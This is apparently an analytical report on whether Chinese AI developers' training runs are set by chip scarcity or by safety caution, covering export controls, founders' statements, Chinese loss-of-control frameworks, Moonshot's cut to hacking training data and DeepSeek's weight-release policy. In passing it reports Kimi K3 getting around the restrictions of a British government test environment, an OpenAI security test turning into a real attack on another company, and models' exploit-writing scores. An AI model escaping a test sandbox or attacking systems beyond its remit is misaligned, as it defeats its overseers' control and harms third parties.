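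Moonshot's forecast allows a rough estimate of how much the company depends on foreign chips. Suppose each major release takes a fixed amount of compute, and that compute alone determines the time between releases. If losing overseas chips doubles that time from six months to twelve, those chips must have supplied half of the company's compute. If two of the six months go to work that more chips would not speed up, the compute-limited part grows from four months to ten, and the overseas share is 60%. A longer delay would imply a higher share. A company that had been using much less compute than its chips could provide could have absorbed some of this loss without changing its schedule.

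However, this is a forecast, and Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate, since blaming Washington could win it sympathy from Beijing or give it an excuse for investors. American officials who want to defend the rule might welcome the same explanation. Moonshot is still looking for alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported on November 5 that the company was in talks about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and was also interested in training capacity. If those chips were B200s, one such cluster would exceed the new threshold about 24 times over, so the operator would need a licence in Europe too.

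Z.ai should be less exposed, because it has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. But the rule might still delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai also relies on foreign compute for some of its work, or that its own data centre cannot yet take over a training run of this size.

### Did developers scale up when they could?

In the past two years, some Chinese companies have gained access to more training chips through overseas rental, new domestic clusters and, on a small scale, permitted imports.

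Renting chips abroad has the longest record. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their best models at least partly in Southeast Asia, then run them in China on domestic chips. DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about four times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.1, released a month earlier. If access to chips abroad had raised Alibaba's K, one would expect such a difference. But Alibaba is also far richer than DeepSeek, Epoch AI considers its estimate for Qwen3-Max speculative, and it is not known how much of that model's training took place abroad.

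Moonshot is a clearer case, because money and chips can be partly separated. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that foreign Nvidia chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The dispute is mostly about which chips Moonshot used and whether that was legal, and the other reports agree that Moonshot depended heavily on compute abroad.

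Within weeks of K3's launch, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot's next model would be significantly larger and that the company was seeking more Blackwell chips for it. In September, Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share sale, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, which notes that American controls had restricted chips but not capital. A company that plans a larger model, looks for money and searches Asia and Europe for chips is probably not close to a safety limit on its training runs. If Moonshot has such a limit, it expects K4 to stay below it.

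Not every reported deal concerns a large training run. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract, which Moonshot disputes, for 32 servers with banned chips. At eight chips per server, the 256 chips would equal about 640 H100s, fewer than the new rule allows abroad without a licence. They would be useful for experiments or for serving users.

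Domestic clusters have had a slower effect. In mid-June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, although several laboratories were experimenting with it. Two weeks later Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it had trained on a new domestic cluster with three times as much compute as its previous large model, LongCat-Flash. That 2025 model had about 27 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

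DeepSeek's experience was worse. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed its next generation of models, and they argue that without export controls DeepSeek would have released V4 by September 2025. It released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3. Their argument assumes that Huawei would have had all the memory it needed, so the length of the delay is uncertain. But the delay shows why new domestic chips do not immediately lead to larger training runs. Engineers first have to rewrite software, find faults and learn which methods work on the new hardware. Meanwhile, a developer may have more chips than before but train nothing larger, which an outsider could mistake for restraint. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and would probably face a similar delay.

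In every case with a visible result, developers that got more chips trained larger models or started planning them. This is evidence against a low safety limit on training compute at these companies. It is weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general, because journalists would have little to report if a company received chips and chose not to use them for a larger run. All of these runs were also small by American standards, so a company may have a limit at 10²⁷ FLOP that would not show up in these cases.

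### The chips Beijing kept out

Some of the scarcity since 2025 has been Beijing's choice. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and by the end of the year China had banned foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

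Beijing was also reluctant to let in the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. In July, officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could receive limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but James found that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the waiting chips. If each used about 1.5 kilowatts, as chips at Huawei's Horinger site do, 600,000 would need 900 megawatts, five times Horinger's total consumption.

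The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October 25. Assuming a price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Li had found that deliveries before then were negligible. Some of the stock may have come through intermediaries, Nvidia may have recorded some of it as sales to other countries, or the sources may have been wrong.

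If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back more training compute than Huawei will add in 2026. The chips equal about 600,000 H100s, while the part of Huawei's output best suited to training equals 490,000. Even the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, in one place and with enough power, could perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, far more than any published Chinese training run.

Chinese companies wanted these chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that both governments still allowed, worth over $35 billion at list prices. These companies had money, but the two governments limited what they could buy.

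Beijing's motive seems to be independence from American suppliers. AsiaOne attributes the withheld approvals to concern about reliance on US technology, and Washington had given grounds for that concern by cutting off H20 sales and then restoring them within three months. Beijing also suspected that American chips had hidden functions, and neither reason concerns the danger of large AI models.

The details of the policy support the same conclusion. The officials who offered limited numbers of H200s in July wanted companies to use them for training and move inference to Chinese chips. A government that feared the dangers of larger models would have had most reason to keep the chips out of training. Patel and colleagues also report that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei most needs to make more AI chips. The Chinese government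 seems to want more compute, provided that Chinese companies make the chips.

This still counts as scarcity when explaining a developer's training run, because Tencent cannot train on a chip held in a Hong Kong warehouse, whichever government is responsible. But which government is responsible matters a great deal when predicting the effect of a change in American policy. Looser export controls would add little to K as long as Beijing refused the chips, and an observer who saw no growth in Chinese training runs afterward could wrongly conclude that developers were being careful.

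### Why November 2026 is hard to read

In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, the rental rule took effect and Chinese companies were struggling with new barriers to distillation, all within a few weeks. American policy had also been inconsistent that year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau that issued the rental rule had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, several causes will have contributed, and their separate effects will be hard to measure because the changes came so close together.

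An effect can also reverse over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip industry. The same rule could therefore lower K in 2027 and raise it in 2032.

Comparing companies could help, because they do not all depend on the same chips. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad, DeepSeek has trained mainly in China, and Meituan has a domestic cluster that the rental rule does not cover. If Moonshot's growth depended on foreign chips, Kimi K4 should arrive late or be smaller than planned, while DeepSeek and Meituan keep their usual pace. If all three slow down together, a shared cause such as blocked distillation becomes more likely. The comparison would be rough, since there are only a few companies and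 Moonshot may have distilled more than the others. The first useful results should come around the middle of 2027, when K4 is due if Moonshot loses its overseas compute.

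## What do Chinese developers and officials say limits training?

Developers know which training runs they planned, which they dropped and why, so their explanations could settle much that outsiders can only estimate. In nearly all the explanations they have given, they blame a shortage of compute. Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more than the companies do, but they also want the country to have much more compute.

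### What DeepSeek's founder told a journalist and his investors

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. At the time, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company, which was not looking for investors. Liang also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. By that estimate, a company with a tenth of an American rival's chips had a fortieth of the rival's effective compute. Liang wanted better designs partly so that DeepSeek could scale up to larger models.

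Liang's later remarks come from a leak. In spring 2026, during DeepSeek's first round of outside fundraising, he spent four hours answering investors' questions online. A purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet in late July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it by July 23, when Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on minutes of the meeting.

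The substance of Liang's reported comments is probably genuine. *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (TMTPost, 2026) had reported in May that he was telling investors much the same about his aims, and *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described the four-hour meeting in June. A forger could have worked from those reports, but it would be odd for DeepSeek to react to a forgery as it did. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company suspended its next funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. The exact wording is less reliable, since journalists and translators have worked from what they variously call minutes, a transcript and a recording.

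According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between DeepSeek and the American laboratories, even in talent, to compute. He blamed the shortage on both export controls and lower investment. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It therefore probably had fewer than 10,000 when it trained V4, released in April. At 30% utilisation, that would have limited a 90-day run to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

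One of Liang's claims can be checked with the formulas used earlier. He said that the largest AI models have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. If such a model used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat-2.0 did, it would need:

6 × 8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

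DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would take about 11 months to complete this run at 30% utilisation, so the run was out of reach with the hardware it had. Money seems to have been less of a constraint, since DeepSeek had just raised about $7.4 billion. The run would take about 157 million chip-hours, which would cost $160 million to $310 million at $1 to $2 per chip-hour. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of a model's total compute, which would bring the total cost to perhaps $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion.

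Liang's claim could still be true if such a model needs far more data or reinforcement learning, or if DeepSeek has to pay far more for chips than an American company would. Otherwise he was exaggerating. In 2024, when he wasn't seeking investment, he said money was no obstacle. Two years later, he told people who were about to invest that money was an obstacle. He may have been sincere both times, since training had become much more expensive, but the 2024 statement is better evidence that chips were the problem.

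In Momentum Works' translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang also gave explanations that have little to do with chips. He said that China spreads its resources thin because too many companies are building the same kind of model, whereas the United States has about three. This would make each company's K smaller than the national chip supply suggests. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data for post-training. In one answer he called this work too expensive to do on an American scale, and in another he said that only time, not money or chips, limited its pace. A shortage of such data can make a model worse without making its training run smaller.

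### An admission about chips and a silence about danger

One of Liang's remarks weakens his own case. Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang said those companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

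This admission exposed DeepSeek to American penalties and made its shortage sound less severe, so Liang had little reason to invent it, except perhaps to reassure investors. It also makes the figure of 20,000 chips harder to trust. In 2024, the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. Both numbers can be right only if the figure in the minutes excludes chips that belonged to High-Flyer or that Liang preferred not to count.

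The Huawei Ascend chips add less to K than you would expect from their number. Liang counted four of them as one of Nvidia's newest chips, which Cunningham finds reasonable for inference. But in training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends equal only about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four hours. The investors had little reason to raise them, but if Liang had expected to stop at some level of capability, he would have been hiding an important business risk from people buying shares in his company. He told them he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models. He wanted each model to help DeepSeek build the next one faster, and he expected AI to accelerate AI research. This plan, like MiniMax's use of early versions of M4 to develop later ones, is evidence against a fear of self-improving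 AI. Liang may worry less because he expects AGI to arrive gradually, without a critical point.

Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, uses "restraint" to describe Liang's willingness to forgo short-term gains in pursuit of AGI. That kind of restraint frees compute for training.

### What other Chinese developers say

In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then of Alibaba, told a meeting hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute and left little for next-generation research. His remarks appear in eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which relies on reporting by the South China Morning Post. They are consistent with DeepSeek's limits on free users later that year. Alibaba could therefore have trained a larger model by serving fewer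 customers, so its shortage was partly a commercial choice.

Others at the meeting named different obstacles. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said China needed better chipmaking, but also wider business adoption and more spending on basic research. He thought Chinese researchers were good at getting a lot out of a few chips but too risk-averse to invent the next approach. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, complained of constant pressure to deliver products. He also suspected that the gap was widening, because American companies keep their strongest models private. The speakers gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. In the published accounts, none of them mentioned safety as a reason for the gap.

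Engineers' technical reports are often more specific. Meituan wrote that memory was the main bottleneck in training LongCat-2.0, and that its chips had less of it than Nvidia's H800. Cunningham points out that this rules out the Ascend 910C, the chip other observers had inferred, and suggests the older 910B or something similar. He estimates that training on such chips at 30% utilisation would have taken about 1.7 million accelerator-days, which fits Meituan's figure of "millions". If he is right, Meituan used slow chips reasonably well, and the very low utilisation calculated earlier came from assuming a faster chip. A complaint this detailed is better evidence than a founder's general remark, because other engineers can check it against the rest of the report.

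### Has any developer said it cut a run for safety?

No Chinese developer is known to have said that it reduced, delayed or cancelled a training run on safety grounds. The closest commitment is DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026, which applies to finished models. It requires one approval to offer a model online and another to publish its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

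In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a statement of this kind, saying that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning so that safety and monitoring could catch up with its models. Liu (2026) writes in the Chinese report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold afterwards. Some commenters wondered whether other laboratories would use the same explanation to hide disappointing training runs, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. OpenAI had incentives to announce caution, but it also gave details that could embarrass it, including that a security test in July had turned into a real attack on another company.

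The silence of Chinese companies is weak evidence that none of them has cut a training run for safety. Suppose there was a 20% chance that at least one had, and a 50% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing lowers the 20% to 11%. A company that trails its rivals may not want customers to know that it has slowed down, and a company that never got near its safety limit had nothing to announce.

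### Who benefits from blaming chips?

An explanation deserves more weight when the speaker would lose something by giving it. The table lists what the speakers stood to gain and lose.

| Statement | What the speaker could gain | What the speaker could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Liang to a journalist, 2024: the problem is chips, not money | Sympathy for relief from export controls | Little, though it reveals dependence on foreign chips |
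| Liang to investors, 2026: compute explains the whole gap | An excuse for weaker models, and more money for chips | A lower share price if investors think the shortage will last |
| Liang to investors, 2026: DeepSeek trails by 12 to 18 months | Credit for honesty | A lower share price |
| Liang to investors, 2026: DeepSeek can get noncompliant chips | Investors' confidence in its supply | Its legal position in the United States, and part of its excuse |
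| Lin at a public meeting, 2026: serving users takes most of the compute | A larger research budget | His employer's reputation for research |

The third row is the clearest example of someone admitting something against their own interest. Outside estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind, and a founder selling shares would normally prefer to report a smaller gap. Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with models that the American companies had not released.

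Liang's complaint about chips is more credible because he made it to investors behind closed doors, where he was not lobbying Washington for looser controls. The investors could also ask for documents before they paid. But he still wanted to impress them, and he could hardly count on secrecy with more than a hundred institutions involved in the financing. His own stake is a better reason to believe him. He put in 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, so he would have borne part of the loss from any decision based on a false account.

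Even if all these speakers lack chips, chips may not set the size of every run. MiniMax's founder also blamed compute for M4's weaknesses, but a company could truthfully say this in any year, because every developer, including the American ones, would like more chips. Statements about particular numbers and decisions are more useful, and they do point to scarcity. DeepSeek could not have carried out the run Liang described with the chips it had, regardless of his views on its safety.

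### Officials have described loss of control in detail

The Chinese government has written more explicitly than the companies about the danger of losing control of AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, traces the idea to the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

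Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also added "preventing loss of control" to one of its governing principles. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

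The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, raised a different danger in an article of September 13, 2026. He warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. A government that fears attacks by foreign models may well conclude that it needs more capable models of its own for defence. Chen's warning is therefore weak evidence of support for smaller training runs, although both he and Xi were talking about the risks of advanced AI.

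These statements are good evidence that Beijing has considered the problem. But making them required little sacrifice, and none specifies an amount of compute or a level of capability at which a developer should stop.

### Chinese rules apply mostly after training

No binding Chinese rule appears to limit the size of a training run. The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties. China's main regulation for generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. It requires developers to use lawful training data but does not limit how much compute they may use. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

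In the newest instructions, issued in May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies set guidelines for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers are told to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A company can follow them with a model of any size. Chinese standards also let developers hire outside assessors. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, but Beijing has not.

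Chinese law may not show every limit on training. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 without passing any law, and they could restrain a training run in the same way. There is no sign that they have done so, and the government's published plans go in the opposite direction.

### The state is paying for more compute

Chi and Xu report that China's "intelligent computing power" reached 2,592 exaFLOPS (1 exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of September 2026. They put growth at 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 exaFLOPS a year earlier. If the figure refers to 16-bit precision, as an official total for June 2025 did, it equals the theoretical peak of about 2.6 million H100s. Like the June 2025 total, it is a better measure of official ambition than of what one developer can train.

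The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is more specific about large clusters. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the plan supports national computing hubs, government purchases of computing services and exploring "ultra-large" clusters. Such clusters would raise K directly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and notes its repeated calls to "accelerate".

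The plan restricts where local governments may build data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that this is meant to stop officials from wasting money on sites with too little power or too few customers. A national network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. The building restriction could be mistaken for an attempt to slow AI down, but both measures would give developers more usable compute from the same chips.

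State-owned companies also advertise large training runs. In late November, China Telecom ran a three-day live broadcast of the control screens of a training system with more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Its new model, Xing4.1-Preview, has only 17 billion active parameters, so the broadcast is evidence of official pride in Chinese hardware, not of frontier-scale training.

### How China answered the American calls for a slowdown

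On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down in improving their models. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Amodei also supported continued chip controls against China and wanted similar limits on the pace of development there.

China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, goes further and argues that the real aim is to protect market dominance. It says expensive tests and audits would burden latecomers more than leaders, who could easily pay for them. An analyst interviewed for the article said the Americans wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into a permanent barrier. The article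 also compares the companies' statements with their business plans, noting that Anthropic had agreed to spend $35 billion with one computing provider, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Chinese critics' argument has some force, because the gap between the two countries would remain if both slowed by the same proportion, and Amodei had openly said that he wanted the United States to keep its lead. Some Americans agreed with the critics, including the former White House official David Sacks, who called the proposal regulatory capture. But a proposal can serve its backers' interests and still reduce a real danger. OpenAI's pause in August also counts against the claim that the American companies have given up nothing. And Beijing has an interest in rejecting a slowdown while it is behind, so its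 reply does not show whether officials think the risk is small.

Chinese scientists who advise the government have since given a more general reason for refusing. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions adopted "because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. This is stronger evidence against a training limit than the Global Times article, because Gao objected to the policy itself, not only to the people proposing it.

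When Reuters published its story on September 14, AI was still due to feature prominently in talks between the two governments later that month. Public rejection before a negotiation can be a bargaining position, particularly when the other side wants limits and also controls the supply of chips.

### Why the absence of a limit says little about later policy

A government that expects its developers to run short of chips does not need to cap their training runs. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming it used as much data as LongCat-2.0. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not cap them. A Chinese cap at that level would not have affected K3.

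Suppose a government that will eventually limit training has a 95% chance of having no limit today, and one that never will has a 99% chance. Finding no limit today then hardly changes the odds of which kind of government China has. Beijing also had reasons not to adopt even a cap too high to restrict training now. Such a cap could have won some goodwill, but Beijing would have accepted a principle that could hurt it later, when Chinese chips are plentiful, and given away something it could trade for looser export controls.

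Chinese regulators also tend to wait until a concrete risk appears. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan endorses this "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and then step in quickly. They treated internet companies this way for years before suddenly cracking down. A Chinese limit on training is therefore more likely to come after an accident than in anticipation of one, and could come with little warning. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment that month, but in December Gao was still arguing against limits on development.

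## Which Chinese safety measures does a chip shortage not explain?

Chinese companies' actions on safety are better evidence of their caution than their statements, particularly when a measure disadvantages them and saves no compute. In late 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a new model, and DeepSeek set conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models. Something other than caution could explain each measure, but a chip shortage explains neither well.

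### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website in late October 2026. According to the announcement, the model is Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. As post-training increased, the model also got better at finding software weaknesses and writing exploits, which are programs that use a weakness to take control of a computer.

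Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this ability to two sources. One was security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and the other was a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared two versions of the model on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual defences switched on, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version Moonshot released solved 81.0%.

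The 90.5% is therefore the score of an unreleased version of the same model, so this comparison tests the effect of removing the data better than one with an older model would. However, Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and it has published too little about the training to show that the data removal was the only difference between the two versions.

Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller. If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, the chance of succeeding at least once in three would be 1 − (1 − p)³. A score of 90.5% then implies p ≈ 54%, and 81.0% implies p ≈ 43%. On that assumption, removing the data would have cut the success rate of a single attempt by about a fifth. This is only a rough estimate, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

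Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score would have risen by 57.5 points if Moonshot had not removed some of the model's hacking skill. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of the skill seems to come from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

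### How much caution does the removal show?

A chip shortage doesn't explain the removal, which saved no compute. If Moonshot trained the second version only for the comparison, it even used scarce compute on a model it did not intend to release.

But the measure also didn't make Moonshot's training smaller, because the company greatly increased its post-training compute while removing the data. A developer that can remove a dangerous skill from a model has less reason to stop at a given size, so removing the data may raise S, the largest run Moonshot considers safe. The removal is therefore not a sign that Moonshot was near its safety limit, and may have moved the company further from it.

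The commercial cost was probably small. Some customers want a model that can find weaknesses, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders check old code that nobody has reviewed. But most programmers would not notice what was missing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general programming work, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

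Moonshot also stood to gain good publicity. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, presented the curbs as a response to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. In the earlier illustration, a voluntary act that required a large sacrifice was six times as likely from a cautious developer as from any other, and it raised the probability that the developer was cautious from 20% to 60%. The ratio should be lower for an act that requires little sacrifice and earns good publicity. If such an act is only twice as likely from a cautious developer, the probability rises from 20% to 33%.

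Moonshot also stated the principle it followed, which is that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, but this is hard to check because the claim is based on Moonshot's own test. On Raschka's index of general ability, K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed models by only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. If Moonshot's claim is true, the model trails further in hacking than in general ability, which is plausible for a model trained without security data.

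The principle allows Moonshot to publish more dangerous models as American companies release theirs. It would hold Moonshot back only if the company caught up with them. Since anyone with the weights can train the model further, a skilled user could restore some of the missing material.

### Alibaba and Tencent announce similar steps

The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer. The article gives no test scores for either company, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

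Three companies took the same kind of step within weeks, so the step is weaker evidence about any one of them. A shared cause is more likely, such as advice from officials, a common fear of foreign criticism or a new industry norm. The Minister of State Security had warned in September that American models could threaten China's infrastructure, and an attacker could use a downloadable Chinese model for the same purpose. Officials might therefore have privately asked companies to limit hacking skills, though there is no public evidence that they did. The companies could also have decided to do so independently, since all of them had seen hacking ability rise quickly in 2026.

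### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek previously released all model weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to its undated description of how its models work. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a new policy under which it might keep some weights private.

Under the policy, DeepSeek will assess whether a model could help carry out large cyberattacks, make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and use, or manipulate large numbers of people or important decision-makers. The policy also covers loss of control.

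In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with two groups of existing ones, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models. The comparison puts the model in one of three levels:

| Level | Dangerous capability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to a red line, strict safeguards, tests without external guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
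| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red line, plus committee approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns the levels separately for each area. A model can therefore be L1 for biological weapons and L3 for cyberattacks, even if its overall test scores are ordinary.

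A red line is a level of harm the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They are defined by where a model runs, who might misuse it and which abilities would make the harm possible. There are no fixed numerical limits, so much depends on the judgement of the people doing the analysis. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish that analysis for its most capable models.

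DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights. On its own servers, it can add filters that check requests and answers. These filters do not come with the weights, so before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must test the model as a downloader would run it. For L2 models, it must also consider releasing in stages.

These conditions save no compute. Publishing weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips, while keeping them private sends every user to DeepSeek's servers. A developer that already limits its free users would therefore have a reason to publish more weights.

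An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they may invite outside experts. Model evaluators must work independently of those who manage the release, but the committee makes the final decision and consists mostly of employees. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

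### A policy that disappeared the next day

On December 4, 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. Users had saved copies, and Chinese outlets continued to discuss them. No outlet appears to have reported that DeepSeek restored the document or explained its removal.

DeepSeek may still follow the policy, since the document it removed was only a summary of internal rules. The company may have wanted to correct an error, or to calm developers who feared that it was giving up open weights. But the removal shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise of this kind. If DeepSeek published an L3 model without the required safety margin, it would be breaking a rule that it no longer displays, and it would face no penalty.

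### Why the strictest level does not apply while DeepSeek is behind

All three levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed one scores 95. A new DeepSeek model that scores 90 is L2. If the best open model scores 96 a year later, another DeepSeek model that scores 90 is L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, although it is as good at hacking as the first.

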